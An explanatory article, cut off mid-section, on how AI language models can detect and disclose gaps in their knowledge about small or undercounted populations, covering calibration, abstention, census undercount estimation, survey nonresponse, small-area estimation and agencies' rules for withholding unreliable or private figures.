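# Detecting and disclosing what AI models do not know about small or undercounted populations

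## What it means for a model to know what it does not know about a group

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer people's questions. As readily as they ask about whole countries, people ask about minorities and small communities. The models usually answer, although little reliable data exists on many of these groups. The technical problem is to find out whether a model's behaviour changes when it lacks information. Public agencies also have to decide what to tell residents about the limits of a model they deploy.

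Suppose a county health department runs an AI assistant, and a resident asks it what share of adults in their tribal community of 400 people has a disability. The assistant replies "about 24%". That number could be baseless for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Three sources of ignorance

Perhaps nobody ever collected or published the figure. This is a structural gap, meaning that no model could have learned the number and none can look it up. The American Community Survey, the main yearly household survey in the United States, asks about disability. But it samples only about one household in nine over five years, with a higher rate in thinly populated areas, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2021), a handbook for users of tribal data. If the 400 people live in 130 homes, the survey would reach about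 15 homes at that rate, and perhaps 30 adults. If the true share is 20%, a simple random sample of 30 adults has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Of the 618 American Indian and Alaska Native areas listed by the U.S. Census Bureau (2014), 102 had fewer than ten survey cases in the five years to 2012. Agencies also withhold (or "suppress") some figures that they consider too unreliable or too revealing.

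In other cases, the figure exists but the model does not know it. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's demographic and health statistics, then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Official sources publish all the answers. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the British and American versions and 20% on the Nigerian one. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the format of the data, because the Nigerian numbers are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

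A model may have stored a figure that it fails to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, checked whether they could complete it, and then asked ordinary questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts from the Wikipedia text. Without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked in other ways, and recall was much worse for obscure subjects than for popular ones. Models absorb Wikipedia better than almost any other text, so completion rates are probably lower for tables in a survey report. But Afolabi and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so some of the Nigerian figures they describe as absent may be stored but hard to recall.

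In the remaining and worst case, the model has learned the published figure correctly, but the figure is wrong. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) linked 4.1 million survey respondents to later death records. Of the people who had identified themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native and then died, only 59% had that race on their death certificates. The study found a gap in life expectancy between this group and the US average that was 2.9 times as large as in unadjusted official statistics. Their race was missing from certificates most often for deaths from heart disease and cancer, and less often for deaths from violence, drugs and alcohol. A model trained on the official tables would therefore understate how early people in this group die and get the mix of causes wrong. Census undercounts can distort the record in a similar way.

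When a figure exists but the model does not know it, web search or a database connection can supply it, but searching does not always help. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models, all since superseded, on questions about US counties. No model reached 15.5% accuracy on the numerical questions. Adding web search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%.

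When a gap is structural, a search can find only related figures, and these can do harm. The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes modelled disability estimates for counties, towns, census tracts and ZIP code areas. It produces them using small-area estimation, which supplements thin local data with information from elsewhere. The list doesn't include tribal communities, so a search on the resident's question may well return the county's rate.

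*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied a close analogue in medicine by asking models which disease a drug treats, with "Not enough information to tell" as one of the options. When the accompanying passage named only the broader family of diseases, three small open models declined 13.8 percentage points less often than when it mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Explicitly instructing the models to abstain did not stop this. Whether large current models do the same when given a county's rate and asked for a tribe's is untested. That case is harder in one respect, because no reference work converts a county's rate into a tribe's, whereas a medical reference can list the diseases in a family.

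When a model queries an agency's database, an empty result does not show whether the agency never collected the number, withdrew it or withheld it. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), which tests models that translate questions into database queries, describes the reason for a missing number as valuable information for users, but leaves unanswerable questions to future work.

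### Questions about a group, questions from it, decisions on its members

The resident's question is about the community. Members of the community might also ask the same assistant questions, in their own language or idiom, on matters unrelated to the community, such as vaccination hours. And the county might use a model to make predictions about individual members, for instance to choose whom a nurse should visit first. A model can do well in one of these roles and badly in another.

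*NaijaFacts* separates the first two by asking every question in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. Average accuracy on American statistics fell from 50.2% in English to 26.6% in Yorùbá. Accuracy on Nigerian statistics was lower still, at 20% in English and 11.2% in Yorùbá. Fluency did not predict accuracy either. One model adapted to Nigerian languages had as much training material in Igbo as in Hausa, and its developers rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. It still answered 6% of the Igbo questions correctly, compared with 12% of the Hausa ones.

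Which obstacle is larger also depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier benchmark of everyday African culture, where language was the larger obstacle. So even the finding that a model is weak on Nigeria is too coarse to apply from one use to another.

Predicting what individuals need is even less closely related to knowing facts about the group. A model could rank residents' need for a visit quite well from age and medical history without knowing any correct statistics about the tribe, or it could recite every published table and still misjudge who needs a visit. Testing its knowledge of the statistics therefore reveals little about its predictions, and vice versa. Good average performance across the county can also hide poor performance on a small group within it.

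### Calibration, ranking, abstention and answer share

"Knowing what it does not know" covers several measurable properties. For example, three assistants could give the same answers to ten questions, three right and seven wrong, and differ only in the confidence attached to each answer.

| Assistant | Confidence on the 3 right answers | Confidence on the 7 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
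|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all | 30% on all | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% on all | 60% on two, 0% on five | Yes | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| C | 95% on all | 85% on all | No | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Assistant A states 30% confidence in each of ten answers and gets three right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Assistant B is too, because it gets three of its five answers at 60% right and none of its five at 0%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It is zero for A and B. For C, 30% of answers are in a group with a gap of 0.05 and 70% are in a group with a gap of 0.85, so the error is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.61.

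AUROC measures confidence ranking. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Three right and seven wrong answers make 21 pairs. All 21 are ties for A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. B orders 15 pairs correctly and ties on six, so its AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. C orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

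Assistant A, which is 30% accurate and reports 30% confidence on every item, is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Grimbly (2026) uses this case in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* to show that a model can have the first property without the second. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence level that equals overall accuracy. This matters for small groups because a model could learn that it is generally poor on tribal statistics, attach the same low confidence to all of them, and pass a calibration test without separating the figures it has from those it invented.

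Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that the information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of a question. An agency can impose abstention by setting a confidence cutoff. The answer share is then the proportion of questions the assistant still answers. With a cutoff of 50%, B answers five of ten questions and its error rate falls from 70% to 40%. With a cutoff of 90%, C answers three, all correctly. No cutoff helps with A, because any cutoff leaves it answering either every question or none.

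C has the worst Brier score of the three, meaning the largest average squared gap between confidence and outcome, but it is the easiest to use because its confidence values only need rescaling. Grimbly points out that rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged if it keeps the order of answers, so it can repair C but cannot help A.

A model can abstain too often or too rarely. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends a test set with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, since a model that refuses everything would get all the unanswerable ones right. The guide calls good refusal behaviour "well-calibrated", a looser use of the word than the one above, so a buyer who reads that a product is calibrated should ask which meaning is intended.

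A model can have wide factual knowledge and still fail to abstain when it does not know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second among current models for factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate", the firm's measure of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, is 59%.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

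All of this presumes a confidence number for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it produces them. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can simply compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Open questions are harder because equivalent answers, such as "24%", "about a quarter" and "24 percent of adults", split the probability among them. Many commercial providers do not release these probabilities.

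Asking a model to state how sure it is as a percentage requires no such access. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way and included 50 questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these questions, the stronger models mostly gave 25%, the chance level with four options. That is encouraging, but the prompt had asked for a probability and told the models that 25 meant a random guess.

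Models do much worse without such a cue. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of answerable medical questions correctly, but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct choice. The prompt had not warned it that some questions had no answer. The older GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of such questions without that warning and around half with it. The comparison with *ConfidenceBench* is loose because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that some of the failure comes from what the prompt asks for. A resident who asks about disability will not add a warning. Models can also state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering systems from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of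 100.

The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. Grimbly drew ten answers per question and used the share that matched the most common one as its measure. This works on any model but takes ten times as many queries. It can miss a model's ignorance about a small group, because a model that substitutes the national disability rate every time will show perfect agreement.

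### A good answer to the opening question

The resident's question has several parts an assistant can answer and one it perhaps cannot, so a flat "I don't know" would leave out what the county does have. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions like this, where a model should abstain on only part of the question.

The assistant should first check whether a published figure exists. The U.S. Census Bureau's My Tribal Area tool shows survey results, with margins of error, for many tribal areas. If the community is listed, the assistant should give the figure, its margin of error, and the five years it covers. It should also explain that the survey samples addresses, so the figure includes non-members who live in the area and leaves out members who live elsewhere.

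"Disability" needs a definition too. The CDC notes that its six survey questions emphasise "serious" difficulty, which may exclude people with milder impairments, and that estimates differ between surveys. If an assistant combines a rate from one survey with a definition from another, it applies the rate to a group that the rate does not describe.

If there is no figure, the assistant should say so, explain why if it can establish the reason, and label any substitute as a substitute. It might say, "I found no published disability figure for adults in your community. The county has an estimate, but it comes from a statistical model and covers a different population, so it may be far from the true figure for your community. The tribal health office may have its own count."

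## How statisticians measure missing people and decide what not to publish

An assistant that looks up a figure for a small community depends on official statisticians to have found the community's members, gotten answers from them and decided whether the result was fit to publish. Errors in these steps may not be visible in the published table. Statisticians can estimate how wrong a figure may be, and agencies have rules for withholding figures they do not trust, but a language model that repeats a number from memory applies neither safeguard.

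### Counting the people a census missed

To learn how many people a census missed, statisticians count again. Suppose census takers record 900 people in a district, and a separate survey team later records 800. Clerks compare names, ages and addresses and find 750 people on both lists. The census therefore caught 750 of the 800 people in the survey, or 93.75%. If it did equally well among everyone else, its 900 people are 93.75% of the true population:

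population = census × survey / matches = 900 × 800 / 750 = 960

Statisticians can estimate how many people a census missed by comparing it with a separate survey, a method called dual-system estimation. If 750 people appear in both, 150 only in the census and 50 only in the survey, the two lists together contain 950 people. The method implies that another ten people are missing from both, for an estimated population of 960. The census counted 900 people, so it fell short by 60, an undercount of 6.25%.

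Statisticians infer those ten by assuming that being in the census does not change a person's chance of being in the survey. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an outside panel's review, describes how the U.S. Census Bureau tries to make this true. The Bureau keeps the two operations apart and has the survey staff compile their own address list. It also allows for differences between groups such as renters and owners, because if it pooled people who are easy to find with people who are hard to find, those in the census would be more likely to be in the survey too.

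The formula does not account for people who avoid both operations. Suppose another 40 people live in the district, in converted garages or with relatives whose lease does not allow them, and avoid all interviewers. The true population is then 1,000 and the true undercount is 10%, but the two lists are the same, so the formula still gives 960 people and 6.25%. Nothing in the lists reveals this error, which is likely to be largest for the groups most wary of officials. Matching mistakes usually make the estimate too high instead. If misspelt names cause 15 of the 750 matches to be missed, the estimate rises to 980 people and the undercount to 8.1%.

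Demographers can check the census without relying on household responses by adding up recorded births, subtracting deaths and adjusting for migration. For the oldest people, they use Medicare enrolment. For children under five in 2020, this method gave an undercount of 5.4%, while the survey gave 2.79%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) attributes the gap to differences in methodology. One likely reason is that households that leave a baby or a visiting grandchild off the census form often leave the same child out of the survey interview.

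This check is little use for small groups, though, because it produces only national figures and the records identify race too poorly to separate most groups. Even for Hispanic children under five, the National Academies panel found that the low and high versions ranged from a slight overcount to a 14% undercount. They differed mainly because one version classified babies by their mother's ethnicity, while the other counted a baby as Hispanic if either parent was.

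### The 2020 US census by group

In 1918, three Black researchers at the Census Bureau, Robert Pelham, Charles Hall and William Jennifer, showed that the 1870 census had missed 10% of the Black population and 2% of the white population (Lee and O'Hare 2024, *Census Accuracy*).

For 2020, the follow-up survey covered about 161,000 addresses. It estimated the national undercount at 0.24%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, so the total was about right. Errors for different groups had largely cancelled out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) gives a standard error only for the nation, but it states which group results differ significantly from zero. At the 90% confidence level the Bureau uses, a result differs significantly from zero if its size is more than 1.645 times its standard error. The last column shows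 the limit this puts on each group's standard error.

| Group | Net error in 2020 | Differs from zero? | Implied standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native people on reservations | −5.64% | Yes | At most 3.4 |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% | Yes | At most 3.0 |
| People of "Some Other Race" | −4.34% | Yes | At most 2.6 |
| Black people | −3.30% | Yes | At most 2.0 |
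| Children under five | −2.79% | Yes | At most 1.7 |
| Renters | −1.48% | Yes | At most 0.9 |
| Non-Hispanic white people | +1.64% | Yes | At most 1.0 |
| Asian people | +2.62% | Yes | At most 1.6 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people | +1.28% | No | At least 0.8 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native people in other tribal areas | +3.06% | No | At least 1.9 |

The last row comes from the slides for the same release, the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Data Quality Results* (2022).

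The reservation figure is the largest undercount in the table and among the least certain. If its standard error is near the limit, the 90% interval runs from almost no undercount to about 11%. The National Academies panel left reservations out of its finer breakdowns because the standard errors were so large.

Summaries of these results often leave out the uncertainty. The panel writes that undercounts "increased substantially" between 2010 and 2020 for Black people and for American Indians on reservations, but the Bureau found neither increase statistically significant. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) includes the Pacific Islander overcount in a table of statistically significant errors, although the Bureau reports that it is not significant. Language models learn from summaries like these as well as from the original tables.

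Standard errors measure only the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample. In 2020, interviewers got no interview at 16.8% of occupied addresses, compared with 3.6% in 2010. Some interviews took place as late as March 2021, when people had to remember where they had been living on 1 April 2020. The National Academies panel warns that some statistically significant results might not be significant if the test also accounted for these problems. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022), the survey also deliberately left out college dormitories, nursing homes, prisons and remote parts of Alaska, where many Alaska Native villages are.

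A small net error can also hide large errors that offset one another. The survey estimated that the census failed to correctly count 13.5% of residents on reservations, compared with 3.5% of non-Hispanic white people. On reservations, duplicates made up 4.6% of census records, and records with details the Bureau had filled in statistically made up another 3.2%. These records bring the total closer to the truth, which is enough for someone who needs only a reservation's population, but they do not recover the ages, incomes or household ties of the people the census missed.

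Details can be wrong even for people who were counted. *The 2020 Decennial Census* (Williams, 2022) reports that a neighbour, landlord or other outsider supplied the information for about 7.4 million occupied households.

These rates are all national, and the Bureau does not publish this survey's results for any area smaller than a state. Even the state results come from a national regression model. The number of people the census missed in a particular tribal community is therefore a structural gap. An assistant could still take a census count of 400, apply the 5.64% rate and reply that the census missed about 24 people. That would present an uncertain national average as a fact about one community.

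### Where no recent census exists

Many countries have no good census to check. Andrew Tatem, a geographer at the research group WorldPop, estimates that the latest round of censuses missed about a third of the world's population, according to WorldPop's *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026). Planners often use gridded population maps instead. These divide the land into small squares and estimate how many people live in each one, using old census totals, satellite images of buildings and other data.

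When a dam floods a valley, its builders have to count the people they resettle. In *Global Gridded Population Datasets Systematically Underrepresent Rural Population* (2025), Láng-Ritter and colleagues compared these counts with five widely used population maps at 307 dam sites in 35 countries. Depending on the map, the estimates were 53% to 84% too low, which is roughly ten times the estimated undercount on US reservations. The comparison covers 1975 to 2010, so newer maps may do better, and valleys chosen for dams may not represent the countryside in general.

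WorldPop, whose map had the smallest error of the five, now offers an AI assistant that answers population questions from its data in ordinary language. People without mapping skills can get an estimate for a remote district within seconds. Using the data should keep the assistant from inventing figures, but its answers can't be more accurate than the map.

### When people do not answer

Most facts about a group's health, income or housing come from sample surveys, where people can go missing in two further ways.

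Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) set out the usual logic of survey weighting in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*. If a person had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, their answer gets a weight of 40, because they stand for 40 people. Someone missing from the survey's address list had no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for that. When selected people don't respond, agencies raise the weights of similar people who did. If half of the selected renters answer, each counts double. This works if the renters who answer resemble those who don't.

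Agencies then often adjust the weights to match known population totals. In the United States, those totals build on the census, so a census undercount can carry over into later surveys.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how much damage nonresponse can do, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). The error in a simple average of the responses is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

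Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between responding and the outcome. Meng's formula follows from the definition of correlation. Let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the outcome. The respondents' average minus the population average equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f).

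Suppose half of a city's one million people have some condition, and 10,000 residents answer a survey about it. Then f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points, so the survey would report 55% instead of 50%. A small difference in response rates is enough to produce that correlation, such as 1.1% among people with the condition and 0.9% among people without it.

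The usual margin of error for 10,000 responses is about 1 point, so the survey would look precise even though its actual error was about 5 points. A random sample of about 100 people would have a typical error of the same size.

Bradley and colleagues found this on a national scale in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A survey that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse Survey by 14, compared with official records of doses given. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, came much closer.

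Putting these errors into Meng's formula, with about 255 million US adults, gives correlations of roughly 0.011 for the Facebook survey and 0.005 for Household Pulse. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. Household Pulse was still 14 points off after weighting for education, race and ethnicity.

Whether uneven response or random error is the larger problem depends on the size of the population. In a truly random sample, the correlation ρ varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the population. In a city of a million, that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 from uneven response is ten times as large. In a community of 400, the standard deviation is 0.05, and random error is usually the larger problem, although uneven response can add to it.

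Meng's formula can't correct a survey, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true answer. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because health authorities had recorded the vaccinations. No such record exists for disability in most small communities.

### Questions and samples the US has cut

Weighting cannot recover answers to questions that were not on the survey. *Federal Data Are Disappearing as Statistical Agencies Face Budget Cuts*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, lists several cuts to US data collection in 2025. After an executive order, questions on sexual orientation and gender identity were removed from the National Health Interview Survey and the National Crime Victimization Survey. The Department of Agriculture ended its annual survey of household food insecurity, so 2024 is the last year of data. The health department suspended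 a survey of new mothers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced the sample of prices used for the inflation index during a hiring freeze, though it later got permission to hire price collectors again.

*2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Statistical Association, tracks 74 education data collections, projects and tools. In July 2026, 25 were inactive, including work on school crime, homeschooling and adults' skills, and nine were continuing with reduced scope. The Census Bureau also cut its 2026 field test for the next census from five sites to two.

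New categories are also arriving late. The government revised its standards for race and ethnicity in 2024, adding a separate category for Middle Eastern and North African people, whom the 1997 standards classify as white. In March 2026, it gave agencies another year to submit their plans for the change. The American Community Survey will keep the 1997 categories in the meantime, so its standard race tables will still include this group in the white total.

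Response rates are also falling. The response rate for the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, fell to a record low of 64% in November 2025.

Pierson and colleagues find that most agencies still release their main statistics regularly, and the agricultural statistics agency plans to enlarge some of its samples. But some series have ended, including the one on food insecurity. A language model trained on older tables can still quote the 2024 rate, and because nothing in those tables shows that the series has ended, it may present that rate as current in 2027.

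### Borrowing information from similar places

When a direct estimate is too noisy, statisticians can use small-area estimation, which the CDC uses to produce its local disability figures. A standard method is the model Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979.

Suppose a survey reaches 25 adults in a small community, and its direct estimate of the disability rate is 30%. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the variance of this estimate is 0.3 × 0.7 / 25, or 0.0084, so its standard error is 9.2 percentage points. A regression across many communities, using facts such as age and income, predicts 18% for a community like this one. Communities' true rates vary around such predictions with a variance of 0.0009, so they typically differ from them by about 3 percentage points.

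The model has two parts:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error, with variance V = 0.0084

true rate = prediction + local difference, with variance A = 0.0009

The task is to average the direct estimate and the prediction. If the direct estimate gets weight w and the prediction gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is w²V + (1 − w)²A. Setting the derivative to zero gives wV = (1 − w)A, and so:

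w = A / (A + V) = 0.0009 / 0.0093 ≈ 0.10

The community's own data get about 10% of the weight. The combined estimate is 18% plus 0.097 × 12 points, or 19.2%. Its expected squared error is A × V / (A + V), about 0.0008, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Shrinkage cuts the stated uncertainty by more than two thirds. With 250 respondents instead of 25, the community's data would get about half the weight.

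That small standard error is valid only if the community differs from its prediction about as much as other communities do from theirs. Suppose its true rate is 30%. The estimate of 19.2% is then about 11 points too low, and its 95% interval, from about 14% to 25%, excludes the true rate. The interval would reach 30% only if the direct estimate were about 84%. The direct estimate of 30% is only 1.3 standard errors from the predicted 18%, so we can't tell from the survey whether the community is unusual or the sample was unlucky.

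The model also treats the sampling variance as fixed and known (Schumacher and Wakefield, 2025, *Small Area Estimation Methods for Multivariate Health and Demographic Outcomes*), but with 25 people that variance is a rough estimate. If none of them reported a disability, the estimated variance would be zero, so the model would put all the weight on the direct estimate and return a rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Statisticians usually smooth the variances first to prevent this.

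The variance also has to reflect how the survey chose people. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so interviewing 25 people in two villages gives less information than interviewing 25 scattered across a region. In Kenyan data on children's weight for their age, Schumacher and Wakefield got a national average of −0.89 with a standard error of 0.009 when they ignored the survey's design, and −0.78 with a standard error of 0.016 when they accounted for it. The gap between the two averages is about 12 times the smaller standard error.

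In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) tested how often intervals from such models miss the true value. They simulated a population of students modelled on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US school test, so they knew every group's true average. They then drew repeated samples and estimated scores for racial groups too small for NAEP to report. Their standard model is a relative of Fay–Herriot that uses individual students' data.

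The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the ten states most similar to the national pattern and 50% of the time in the ten least similar. Yavuz and Kaplan's method, which learns separately for each characteristic how much states differ, achieved 93% in both groups. But its average error was about 11 points on the 500-point scale, compared with the standard model's 5 or so in the similar states and 7 in the others.

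This is a single simulation, and the failure rates will differ elsewhere, but it suggests that the method that best estimates a single number may give poor ranges. An agency that gives residents only the number might prefer the standard model, but one that also states a margin of error has good reason to prefer a method whose intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Language models can also pull their answers about unusual places towards typical values, usually without stating any variance.

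### What agencies withhold because it is unreliable

Agencies that rely on direct estimates need a rule for when not to publish, and some set a minimum sample size. Yavuz and Kaplan report that NAEP requires 62 students in a group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. PISA, the international school test, requires 30 students from at least five schools. In some years, the NAEP rule has left the scores of American Indian and Alaska Native students unreported in more than 40 states.

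The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the main US health surveys, also considers the width of the confidence interval. Under its 2017 standards for proportions, the agency withholds a percentage if the sample, or the equivalent number of independent respondents, is below 30, or if the 95% confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, the agency withholds the percentage when the width is more than 130% of the estimate.

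If 6 of 30 adults have a disability, the estimate is 20% and the interval runs from about 8% to 39%. That is 31 points wide, just wide enough for the agency to withhold the estimate under these rules. If 18 of 60 have one, the interval runs from about 19% to 43%, and the agency would publish the 30% estimate. If 3 of 60 have a rarer condition, the interval runs from about 1% to 14%. This interval is narrower, but its width is more than twice the 5% estimate, so the agency would withhold it.

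Other agencies use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. The Australian Bureau of Statistics advises caution with estimates whose coefficient is between 25% and 50%, and considers those above 50% too unreliable for general use. The U.S. Census Bureau applies a similar test to whole tables in the one-year results of the American Community Survey, and drops a table for an area if the median coefficient is above 61%. It also publishes standard one-year tables only for areas with at least 65,000 people. It does not apply the reliability test to the five-year results, which are the ones that cover small communities.

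The same evidence can therefore meet very different fates:

| Publisher | Rule | An estimate of 30% from 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP | At least 62 students | Withheld |
| PISA | At least 30 students from five schools | Withheld |
| National Center for Health Statistics | At least 30 people, plus limits on interval width | Withheld |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Caution above 25%, too unreliable for general use above 50% | Published with a caution (31%) |
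| American Community Survey, five-year | No reliability cutoff | Published with its margin of error |

An assistant cannot assume that a published estimate is reliable. If it quotes an estimate from a five-year table without its margin of error, it leaves out the only warning the Census Bureau gave.

These thresholds are also of little use for judging modelled figures. The Fay–Herriot estimate of 19.2% has a coefficient of variation of only 15%, so it would pass the Australian test without a caution, while the direct estimate of 30% would get one. If the community's true rate is 30%, the figure without a caution would be about 11 points too low. The coefficient of variation measures precision under the model's assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit the group.

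### What agencies withhold to protect privacy

Agencies also withhold accurate figures to protect privacy. If a table shows one death from a rare disease in a village, neighbours may be able to work out who died. The CDC's public database of deaths, WONDER, therefore hides local counts from one to nine. Separately, it marks death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable, so a county with 15 deaths has its count published but its rate carries a warning.

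Privacy rules can also require withholding figures that would be harmless on their own. Suppose a county's three communities have 22, 13 and 5 cases, and the county publishes the total of 40. Hiding only the 5 doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract 22 and 13 from 40. The county has to hide a second figure, perhaps the 13. A blank cell may therefore hide a number that is neither unreliable nor sensitive.

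When a table states why a figure is missing, the reason can help a resident decide where to look next. If the agency withheld the figure as unreliable, it has no precise number to give, and the resident would do better with several years of combined data or a local count. If the agency withheld it for privacy, a precise number may exist, and a tribal health office may be able to obtain it under an agreement. An AI assistant should not try to work out that number. An assistant that can retrieve several tables and do arithmetic could undo the privacy protection by accident.

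Such blanks may become more common in the United States. Pierson and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its statistics to protect privacy. The Bureau can still merge categories or withhold figures, but both methods remove detail about small groups.

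## Theory: why average calibration can hide ignorance about a small group

A statistical agency can withhold a figure for a small group because it knows how many people answered the survey. A user deciding whether to trust a language model's answer often has only the model's stated confidence, which can be right on average and badly wrong for one group.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence. Of these, 950 concern large groups, and 82% of them are right. The other 50 concern a small group, and 42% of them are right. That makes 779 + 21 = 800 right answers, or 80%, so the model's calibration error is zero. Yet it is 38 points overconfident about the small group and 2 points underconfident about the large groups.

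The smaller the group, the less underconfidence on other answers is needed to offset the model's overconfidence about it. If a group accounts for a share p of the answers and the model is d points overconfident about it, an average underconfidence of d × p / (1 − p) points on the other answers cancels the error in the overall average. With only five answers about the group instead of 50, about 0.2 points of underconfidence would cancel the 38 points of overconfidence.

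An auditor could miss the problem even if no other error cancelled it. If 80% of the 950 answers about large groups were right, the total would be 781 right answers out of 1,000, or 78.1%. With 1,000 answers, chance alone can move the percentage by up to about 2.5 points either way, so 78.1% is consistent with perfect calibration.

Errors do cancel in real models. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that LLaMA-65B, an older model from Meta, had a lower calibration error on a 57-subject test as a whole than on most of the subjects separately.

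### Grouping loss

The error that calibration misses is called grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a formula that splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss compares the stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Grouping loss compares that share with each answer's own probability of being right. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew all those probabilities. If every answer within a group has the same probability, the example gives:

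calibration loss = (0.80 − 0.80)² = 0

grouping loss = 0.95 × (0.82 − 0.80)² + 0.05 × (0.42 − 0.80)² = 0.0076

irreducible loss = 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.1524

The total Brier score is 0.16. The small group produces 95% of the grouping loss, but grouping loss makes up less than 5% of the Brier score. Because grouping loss is an average over all answers, it can be low even when the model is unreliable about small groups. When Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for birth dates, its confidence looked well calibrated overall but was badly off for most Indian and Chinese people. Their estimate of the grouping loss, which is a lower bound, was about 2% of the Brier score.

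### Calibration within every named group

Multicalibration is a stricter standard. Within each group in a chosen set, the model's confidence must match the share of its answers that are right, at every confidence level. The groups can overlap.

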